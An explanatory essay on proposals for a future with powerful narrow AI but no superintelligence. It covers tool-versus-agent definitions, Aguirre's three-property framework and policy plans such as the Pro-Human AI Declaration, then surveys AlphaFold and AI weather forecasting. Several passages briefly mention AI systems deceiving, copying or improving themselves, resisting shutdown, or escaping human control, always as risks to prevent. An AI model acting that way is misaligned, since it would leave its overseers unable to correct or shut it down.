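# A flourishing human future with powerful narrow AI and no superintelligence

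## What does it mean to have powerful AI but no superintelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns how to do a task from data or experience, rather than following instructions a programmer wrote out. The leading AI companies want to build systems that match people at nearly all mental work, and some want to go on to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, campaigners and economists argue that humanity should stop before superintelligence and seek health, knowledge and prosperity through AI that people direct. A tool-only world is one that decides against superintelligence and relies on these AI tools instead.

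A future without superintelligence would still contain a great deal of AI. How much depends on whether the limit applies to how many tasks a system can do, how well it does them, or whether it acts on its own. The usual terms for these differences are vague, and people define them in conflicting ways.

### Breadth and skill

A narrow AI system is capable in only one domain, sometimes beyond any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, only predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. General-purpose AI can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) gives writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples. The most familiar type is the large language model, which chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on. These models are trained largely on the single task of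 predicting text, but Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that doing it well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is general.

Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, adds that narrow systems are more predictable than general ones. A chess program may make moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. Even the kinds of things a general model can do may surprise the people who trained it.

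An AI system's breadth and skill vary independently. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets them out in a grid, with one column for narrow systems and another for general ones. The rows rise from the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman", which means better than every human. AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish are in the superhuman row of the narrow column, and superintelligence would be in the same row of the general column. Narrow superhuman AI has therefore existed for years, and a ban on superintelligence would not affect it.

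Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to popularise the term, used it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of that year already qualified, because they could work on almost any topic. Morris and colleagues, who collected nine such definitions, objected that AGI must be reliable as well as broad. Aguirre doubts that "human level" has a definite meaning, since people differ enormously in skill and a machine can be far better than them at arithmetic but worse at something else.

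AGI here means AI that matches people across essentially all cognitive tasks and can act autonomously. Aguirre's standard for "full" AGI is higher, requiring the level of top human experts at essentially everything, which no single person reaches. Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition because developers might build an AGI and choose not to let it act by itself.

### Karnofsky's tool and agent

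The idea of a very capable AI that does not act on its own owes much to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant passage, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps.

Google Maps considers many possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky generalises this into a distinction between tools and agents. Both use a body of data D to calculate which action A would make some quantity P as large as possible. A tool then displays A, what would probably happen along the way, and other actions that score well, whereas an agent carries out A. Watson, the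 IBM system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, ran as an agent when it spoke its answers on the show, but it could have run as a tool by listing its candidate answers with their scores.

The case for safety rests on that second step. A tool is programmed to calculate an answer and show its working, not to make P large in the world, so Karnofsky sees no reason to expect deception. It may still misread a question and rank the wrong option first. A tool also works only with the data in D. If more data would help, it displays a suggestion to collect it, for people to approve.

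Karnofsky thought all this could hold for a general system as well as for a route planner, and called such a system "tool-AGI". The argument assumes that programmers can separate calculating an answer from acting on it. Karnofsky thought this was true of nearly all existing software and guessed, without great confidence, that it is true of intelligence in general. Critics replied that anyone who has the tool can easily make the agent and will want to. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes its title from this dispute.

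Language models don't fit the assumption neatly, because they contain no explicit list of actions and scores for a programmer to print out. They produce text, and the software around the model determines whether that text is advice or action. For example, a chatbot might show its user the command that deletes a file, while a coding agent running on the same model can execute it. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) draws a similar boundary. It does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic, but it does count a system that takes a research question, searches for papers, filters them and summarises the findings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision. Its running example keeps the model, tools, environment and user's request fixed and varies only the user's role, which yields five levels of autonomy.

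There is still no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace inconsistent uses back to the 1970s and find that even leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI's definition describes accomplishing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's refers to a language model directing its own process and use of software tools. Here, "agent" means a system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal without approval at each step.

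The term "tool AI" has a broader meaning now than it did in 2012. It covers any AI that people can control and that serves goals they set, without open-ended goals of its own. Such a system may be general and may take some actions, as long as its autonomy is limited, so the term now includes some systems that Karnofsky would have called agents.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre replaces the single line between tool and agent with three properties, each a matter of degree: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), whose initials spell AGI. Aguirre claims the danger is gravest when all three are high at once, a combination that until now only humans have had.

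Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of the three properties: autonomy, generality or high capability. Examples include a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous only), a small language model (general only) and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go (highly capable, but narrow and easy to control). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and managing them takes serious effort. Aguirre would rule out only systems that combine all three. The tools that remain can still be dangerous. He compares them to a chainsaw, and systems with all three properties to a pet tiger.

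An appendix to the essay gives a test for each property. Autonomy is strong if a system can perform many-step tasks or complex actions of real-world relevance without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, does things its makers never specifically trained it for, and can learn new tasks. Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at what it does best and, in the case of a general model, does so across a broad range of tasks. Applied to five kinds of system, the tests give roughly this result:

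| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | weak | weak | strong |
| Chess engine | weak | weak | strong |
| Question-answering language model | weak in use, easily raised | strong | strong in recent models |
| Coding agent on a general model | strong | strong | strong |
| Team of research agents | strong | strong | strong |

AlphaFold is Aguirre's example of high intelligence without generality. The chess engine is another, although its lack of autonomy is debatable, since it can play a whole game without help. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems on similar scales and gives AlphaGo the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, equipped with software tools. Claude scores higher on the other three scales: generality, goal complexity, and efficacy, which measures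 how much a system can change its setting and how much that setting matters. AlphaGo can affect nothing beyond the board. Aguirre's test includes efficacy in autonomy by counting only actions with real-world relevance, so game-playing systems do not qualify as autonomous.

Language models that only answer questions are hard to classify. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, passed only the test for generality in Aguirre's appendix. Its successor o3 passed the test for intelligence. A recent model that only answers questions therefore has two of the three properties, which makes it what Aguirre calls an oracle: smart, general and passive. The phrase about what someone could easily make a system do complicates this classification. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model's profile can vary hugely with the tools and setting its developer gives it. If connecting a model to a browser and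 a command line is enough to turn it into an agent, the model arguably has all three properties before anyone connects it. Aguirre concedes the difficulty in a footnote, saying that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others.

A coding agent built on a general model already makes that connection. It reads code, edits files, runs the program, looks at the errors and tries again. Its job may sound narrow, but the underlying model is general. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) reports that, in the last days of 2025, updates to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allowed it to finish complex programming tasks far more reliably and with far less supervision. Some technology commentators concluded that AGI had arrived, because a system that can do this can attempt almost any work that people do on a computer.

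Earlier models remained tools mostly because they lacked competence. Aguirre points out that if each step of a 20-step task succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). Small gains in reliability at each step therefore let people hand over much more work. By late 2026, developers routinely offer their strongest general models as agents. On these tests, that puts the models inside the overlap, though they still fall short of top experts in some areas.

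A team of research agents is closer to superintelligence. In such a team, many copies of a model divide up a problem, run experiments and check one another's results. Aguirre's minimum picture of superintelligence is a large number of AGIs, each better than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating superbly. By that standard, a team could be superintelligent even if none of its members is. Aguirre would therefore cap the computing speed of a whole system of connected models as well as that of each model.

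Under the licensing scheme in Aguirre's appendix, a developer could still train a system that is strong in all three properties if a national authority approved its safety plan beforehand. Releasing the system would then require evidence guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays within a set bound. The scheme prohibits such systems outright if they also exceed a cap on computation, either 10^27 arithmetic operations in training (more than any system had used when Aguirre wrote in March 2025) or 10^20 operations per second in use. An expert-level agent might be approved, but Aguirre wants nobody to build full AGI or superintelligence, at least until someone can show how to control them.

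### Two limits that are easy to confuse

A policy of "narrow AI only" would rule out more than a policy of "no superintelligence". Of the five systems in the table, the first would allow only AlphaFold and the chess engine, and the world would give up the other three, including every general chatbot. If the only rule were "no superintelligence", the world could keep all five, as long as the team of research agents did not surpass the best human experts. Read literally, that rule would also let people build AGI and fill offices with autonomous systems as good as humans at every cognitive task.

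Most proposals for a tool-only world fall between these two. Aguirre would allow general oracles, general systems at human level but not above it, and combinations of narrower components that people can monitor and understand. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre* summarises the aim as purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. These proposals restrict how far a general system may act without a person directing it. Many of the strongest systems already act as agents, so such a limit would apply to current products as well as future ones.

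## Who proposes such a future, and what would they build?

The most detailed plans for a tool-only world come from a few non-profit organisations whose members contribute to one another's projects. Aguirre's Future of Life Institute is the most active of them. Its co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, proposed a tool AI strategy in 2024, and the institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. The campaign group ControlAI and the Foresight Institute, which promotes beneficial uses of new technology, have their own plans. Almost all of these plans would postpone superintelligence rather than rule it out permanently, and they differ on what should end the delay.

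### Safety standards and closed gates

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark argues against a strategy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the "entente". Under it, a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and use its military lead and a share of the benefits to get other countries to join. Tegmark objects that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would lose control of its AGI. He wants countries to develop tool AI at full speed instead, as long as each product meets national safety standards.

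Tegmark's tools may act on their own, since his examples include self-driving cars and today's military AI alongside medical research and personalised teaching. He wants tiers of AI regulation that become stricter as the danger rises, much as governments leave hammers almost unregulated but control fentanyl tightly.

Tegmark does not count AGI as a tool, because nobody knows how to control it. Under his proposal, a company could deploy it only after giving regulators a numerical safety guarantee, much as a drug company must quantify a medicine's benefits and side effects before selling it. For comparison, he notes that jet engines fail at a rate below 0.0001% per hour and that the risk of a nuclear meltdown is below 0.0001% per year. The rules would cover AGI's development as well as its release, as they do for bioengineering that could start a pandemic.

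Tegmark expects this to redirect investment, since companies would have to solve the control problem before they could profit from AGI. Engineers know how often jet engines fail because thousands have flown for years, but developers can't collect a similar record for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. They would have to argue from theory or from weaker systems, so the pause could be long. Tegmark says that even "another couple of decades" would be worth the wait, because for now AGI would add little to what tools can deliver.

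Tegmark's strategy can begin without a treaty. The US and China would each adopt standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow. One reader of his essay replied that the underlying disagreement may be about whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. Someone who mostly fears authoritarian rule could accept much of what Tegmark says about control and still want the democracies to race.

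In *Chapter 9* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes closing the "gates" to full AGI and superintelligence, "at least for a while". His cap on computation would do little to limit narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which used about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4. A developer with a fixed budget might use half of it to train a general model and the other half on a few specialities. Aguirre expects this to produce superhuman skill in those specialities and near-human general ability.

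For broader tasks, Aguirre favours systems that combine AI components with ordinary software, with no single component close to AGI. Building them may take more engineering than training one enormous model, but a cap on computation would rule out the enormous model, making the modular design the practical choice. People would still make the important decisions. If a system did act alone, its developer would have to state the probability of failure and justify the figure, ideally with a mathematical proof.

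Aguirre also wants the US government to run an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI. It would develop security mechanisms built into chips, methods for proving that a system has a working off-switch, AI tools that rewrite existing software in a secure form, and a national programme of AI for science. Other products Aguirre proposes include personal assistants with a legal duty to put their users first, systems that trace a claim back to the original data, and neutral mediators for disputes. Aguirre even imagines that people could "talk to a city" through an AI system that combines the views of millions of residents.

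Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". The argument for accepting the delay is that a society can still build AGI later, once someone has shown how to do so safely, but may not get a second chance if it rushes. He is less sure that people could manage the remaining tools, which could displace workers, impersonate people, manipulate their users and help criminals make weapons. He thinks decent institutions probably could, at least while the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Companies have since released much stronger systems, so his assessment no longer applies to the most capable products on sale.

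Aguirre's 2026 essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, extends the complaint to systems far weaker than AGI. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the series, published in May 2026, he argues that races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence can concentrate power and undermine human agency. By this standard, a companion chatbot that made lonely people dependent on it would be a bad product, even though its maker could switch it off at any time. Aguirre's remedies include purpose-built tools, legal liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the AI system and international cooperation.

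### How long the wait would last

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. The first is a set of measures strong enough to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, countries set up international institutions so that those measures survive geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers' attempts to evade them. The third, "Flourishing", is a research programme to create a science of measuring intelligence, methods for engineering AI that is safe by design, and other foundations for "transformative AI under human control".

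The plan includes a role for narrow AI. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, discussed the benefits of narrow AI and the case against self-improving AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. But the plan treats the years without superintelligence mainly as time to prepare for more powerful AI. People who want a tool-only world for its own sake would support the first two phases but might want to stop there.

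*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is openly a plan for reaching superintelligence later. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence ends in disaster. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, the US and China agree to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems build ever better successors, and each side can verify that the other complies. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of making AI systems' goals safe, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. Larsen told Axios for *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

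The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* project, released in August 2025, explores what might happen during such a period through two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the Tool AI scenario, developers concentrate on advanced, controllable and often narrow systems that speed up progress without replacing human judgment. They avoid "too much general or agentic intelligence", which leaves room for some of both. The announcement *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenarios, which run to 2035, as starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

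Petrini and Erkers developed the scenarios by interviewing experts and then collecting several rounds of comments on their drafts. They list 13 contributors to the Tool AI scenario, including Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek, and researchers from Google, DeepMind and Anthropic. The project also posted questions about each scenario's milestones on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people can update their predictions until 2030. The contributors did not necessarily endorse the result, and 13 people whom the writers chose to consult can't represent the whole field.

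Nearly all the interviewed experts nevertheless preferred a future of this kind, at least in the near term. This surprised a reader whose informal polls had found hardly any support for banning AI agents; one poll had one vote in favour out of 39. Erkers replied that the experts had mostly seen tool AI as an interim state, and might have reacted differently to a proposal to make it permanent. Her impression from the interviews was that they thought society could still develop AGI later, after it had absorbed the tools and built institutions that could cope with something stronger. Nobody seems to have asked the experts directly about making tool AI permanent.

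### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Declaration is far shorter than these plans and has much broader support. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that its supporters wrote it at a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in late January 2026. They published it on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies.

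By December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The individuals include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and evangelical leaders. The organisations include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. Some organisations added reservations. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, supports the "spirit" of the principles but wants work at the centre of the debate and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

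One principle would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Another would forbid AI designed so that it can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and this ban has no expiry condition. If self-improvement turns out to be the practical route to superintelligence, the second ban would still block that route after scientists and the public had agreed to lift the first.

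The Declaration is less restrictive about AGI, which its principles do not mention. Developers could build highly autonomous systems, but would first need to pass an independent review if it were not obvious that people could control the systems. The principles also contain little about what anyone should build. The preamble calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that amplify human potential, but most of what follows is a list of things companies must not do.

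The Future of Life Institute released a survey alongside the text to show that the public agrees. *New Poll* (2026) reports the answers of 1,004 likely US voters, who took the survey online on 19 and 20 February. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements and rated individual principles. In the broadest pair, 80% preferred an approach that keeps people in charge, and 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. The first approach had the support of 89% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73% of Donald Trump's.

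That result is weak evidence of voters' views on superintelligence, because the winning statement also included promises to protect children, relationships and privacy, and to hold companies accountable. A voter could choose it for any of those reasons. In a more relevant finding, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, while 9% disagreed. The question described a conditional ban and mentioned no downsides, such as slower medical progress. The answers are evidence that Americans want proof of safety first, but they don't show how many would support a permanent ban.

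Sampling error is a smaller problem. The survey's margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference implies that weighting the answers to match the electorate left the sample about as informative as a random sample of 435 people, which is still more than enough to establish a gap of 60 points. Outside the survey, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) put the cause's supporters in the millions by September.

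### Alternatives to a general ban

Since 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted "d/acc", which stands for the defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential acceleration of technology. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Society would put its effort into those that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, so that attackers gain less from progress elsewhere. Buterin has also suggested an emergency brake that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

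The second scenario from the Foresight Institute follows this idea. It combines bottom-up coordination, infrastructure that protects privacy, and systems built to withstand shocks. Buterin and the economist Glen Weyl were among its contributors. The scenario relies on many independent groups developing technology, but a tool-only world requires all of them to keep to the same limit.

The two approaches can support each other up to a point. Aguirre recommends d/acc as a source of defensive technology, and Erkers discussed combining the two approaches in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). But the approaches conflict over who should have access to powerful models. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing models for anyone to modify, because users can usually remove the safety measures. Those restrictions would leave the strongest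 models with a few companies and governments, which is the concentration of power that d/acc is supposed to prevent. Aguirre acknowledges this tension and proposes public and non-profit AI developers as a partial answer.

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence". Despite the name, he wants AI that serves people, works within limits and tends to concentrate on particular domains, rather than an unlimited system that decides for itself what to do. His aims include "medical superintelligence", which would diagnose illness better than any doctor, and AI that helps develop cheap, clean energy.

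A system that beat every doctor at diagnosis but did nothing else would be superhuman narrow AI, which every programme here would allow. This may explain why Suleyman could sign the Declaration while leading a team with "superintelligence" in its name. Unlike Aguirre's plan, Suleyman's would let a company set the limits itself. If the company's engineers built the medical system on a general-purpose model, outsiders would need a way to check that the system's abilities stopped at medicine.

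Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to stay in control without a ban. The two computer scientists count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will be unimportant. They argue that before AI can transform an economy, researchers must invent new methods, companies must turn them into useful products, and people and organisations must adopt those products. Each step can only happen so fast, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They also expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

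They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. If they are right, a ban on it would prevent nothing and could still do harm. They argue that drastic policies designed for uncontrollable AI would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and they prefer to make society more resilient. They present this future as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it.

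Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and head of policy at the AI Policy Network, disputed this view on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in April 2026, arguing that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. Rapid gains in what AI can do don't settle the matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly claim that the rest of society is slow to put new abilities to use. The main question is whether the dangerous step requires widespread adoption. Only the company that builds an AI has to adopt it for it to accelerate AI research, and supporters of a ban worry about that case most.

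### Where the programmes agree and conflict

| Programme | Main limit | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's tool AI strategy | No AGI without approval | A numerical guarantee of safety |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No full AGI or superintelligence | A demonstration that people can control it |
| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence for 20 years | A mature science of controllable AI |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | No runaway self-improvement | A cautious transition, with superintelligence in 2040 |
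| Foresight's Tool AI scenario | Restraint on generality and agency | Left open; the experts mostly saw it as interim |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | No superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| d/acc | No general ban; an emergency brake | Not applicable |
| Humanist superintelligence | Bounded, mostly domain-specific systems | The company's own decision |
| AI as normal technology | No special limit | Not applicable |

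All nine documents start from the view that people should decide what to hand over to machines, and none rejects narrow tools just because they outperform humans. Their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent documents would provide, because their authors are connected. Aguirre contributed to Foresight's scenario, Tegmark cites *A Narrow Path* as a model for international coordination, and both ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed the Declaration.

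The programmes differ on whether it is wrong for safe AI to replace people. Tegmark's strategy would allow a controllable tool to take over all driving, and he looks forward to the fall in road deaths. The Declaration opposes a "race to replace" people in most jobs and in caregiving and companionship. Unions and religious groups would have reasons to support that position even if the control problem were completely solved.

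Tegmark's proposal and the Declaration also differ in who can lift the limit. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but most of the public still did not want it, Tegmark's regulators could approve it, while the Declaration's ban would remain in force. Either condition could make an interim limit last indefinitely. Tegmark sees "no end in sight" to the difficulty of controlling AGI, and a public comfortable with its existing tools might never vote to allow superintelligence.

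So far the coalition has been able to leave this unresolved, because people who want to delay superintelligence and people who want it never to arrive can support the same ban today, but there are signs of strain. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accuses effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worked on AI risk, of being too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead instead. People who hope that AI will eventually inherit the future would see a world with only AI tools as a temporary stage, while Williams's humanists would have reason to defend it even after the technical problems had been solved.

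## What have specialised AI systems already done for science and medicine?

Plans for a tool-only world assume that specialised AI can do a great deal of good, and Tegmark argues that AGI would add little to that for now. Narrow systems have a long enough record in protein structure, weather forecasting, materials and drugs to test the assumption. They have clearly succeeded at predicting protein shapes and the weather. Their results in materials and drugs are harder to judge, mainly because it takes a long time to find out whether a new crystal or medicine is useful.

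### AlphaFold and protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have determined roughly 130,000 unique structures, less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they know.

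AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, uses evolution as a source of clues. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species can reveal which parts sit close together. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the system does this:

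1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table. A second table has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein.
2. A stack of 48 processing blocks passes information back and forth between the tables. Many of the updates work on three amino acids at a time, because the distances in a real object have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
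3. A final module starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one into place.
4. The network takes its own output as a new input and repeats the process to refine the shape.

DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. It then used the network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other sequences, and trained a new version on a mixture of the experimental structures and the most confident predictions. The main training runs took about 11 days.

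The test was CASP, a competition that biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, and each team predicts them blind. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On CASP's main 100-point scale, winners rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, which is roughly the score that the judges treat as equivalent to an experimental result.

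The system also estimates its confidence in each part of a structure, so biologists know which parts to distrust. Its accuracy falls sharply when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it does poorly on proteins that get their shape mostly from contact with other proteins. It contains no explicit theory of folding, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that no one can yet fully explain why the network works so well. Biologists can still use it because they can compare its predictions with experiments.

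DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), put 365,000 predicted protein structures online in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Their free *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now holds over 260 million. In March 2026 they added 1.7 million predictions of how two copies of the same protein fit together. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

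Newer systems are designed to predict how proteins interact with other molecules, which matters more for medicine. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how a protein and a potential drug fit together, but it can be inaccurate on structures unlike those in its training data. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug design company that grew out of DeepMind, has built a successor that is more than twice as accurate on the least familiar cases and also predicts how strongly a molecule will bind. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, an open system built on a language model. The system is still narrow because the model was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences rather than human language.

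### What biologists did with the predictions

AlphaFold's effect on biology is harder to establish than its accuracy. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate than a baseline of other structural biology, but their publication rate rose by only 2.5%. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were also twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Google DeepMind supported the study, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science*.

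Hill and Stein found that the number of new experimental structures across the field had hardly changed. Both results could be right. If the most productive laboratories adopt a tool first, its users will look more productive even if the tool adds nothing to the total. Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

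Biologists used the predictions even though the total stayed flat. To turn X-ray measurements into a structure, they usually need a similar protein as a starting point, and for unusual proteins there often isn't one. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that, for proteins with no solved relative, the share of experiments that used a starting model rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's release. By the end of the period, more than half of the structures for these proteins came from experiments that used an AlphaFold prediction as the starting model.

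Hill and Stein used a natural experiment to measure AlphaFold's effects outside structural biology. AlphaFold gave biologists a lot of new information about proteins with unknown structures but little about those already solved. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others. In one case, the biochemist Andrea Pauli's team was trying to work out how a zebrafish egg recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a sperm protein whose role in reproduction nobody knew, which led the team to suspect that the protein joins two others to make contact with the egg. Further experiments confirmed this.

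Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, scientists did not shift towards testing potential drugs on the newly predicted proteins. The data are noisy and leave out much of the work inside drug companies, so they may miss some activity. Biologists may also have to learn what these proteins do before anyone would want to target them. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), Jumper himself thinks AlphaFold has made structural biology only about 5–10% more efficient.

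Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has led biologists to study less familiar proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that the share of experimental work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. But *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) found that AlphaFold mostly encouraged more work on proteins that biologists already knew. For a protein that AlphaFold predicts confidently throughout, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up work on already solved proteins rose by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and completely new folds became rarer.

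The two teams use different baselines. Sun and colleagues have to assume that the earlier decline would have continued. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, so they would miss a change that affected all proteins equally. Sun and colleagues express the underlying question as a ratio:

r(z) = h_post(z) / h_pre(z)

Here z is a protein's distance from well-studied ones, and h is the perceived chance that a project on it will succeed, after and before the arrival of AI. AI makes unfamiliar proteins relatively more attractive to researchers if r rises with distance, and relatively less attractive if r falls.

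The answer matters for future AI as well as for biology, because future models will be trained on the results of today's experiments. If Mohnen and Gans are right, AlphaFold's successors will have plenty of detail about familiar proteins but too few examples of unusual ones. A society that relied on narrow systems might therefore have to pay laboratories to study proteins they would not otherwise choose.

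### Weather forecasting

To make a traditional weather forecast, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into cells and solves physics equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them, a few minutes at a time. AI models instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

Most of these AI forecasting models learn from ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 nations, made it by combining old observations with a physics model. Figures from ECMWF (2026) imply that producing ERA5 took about as much computing as 83,000 of its high-resolution physics forecasts. AI forecasts need little computing partly because ECMWF had already done this work.

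In 2023, DeepMind published GraphCast, a weather forecasting model trained on 39 years of historical data from the ERA5 dataset. The model takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and 40 steps make a 10-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one AI chip. In DeepMind's tests, GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time.

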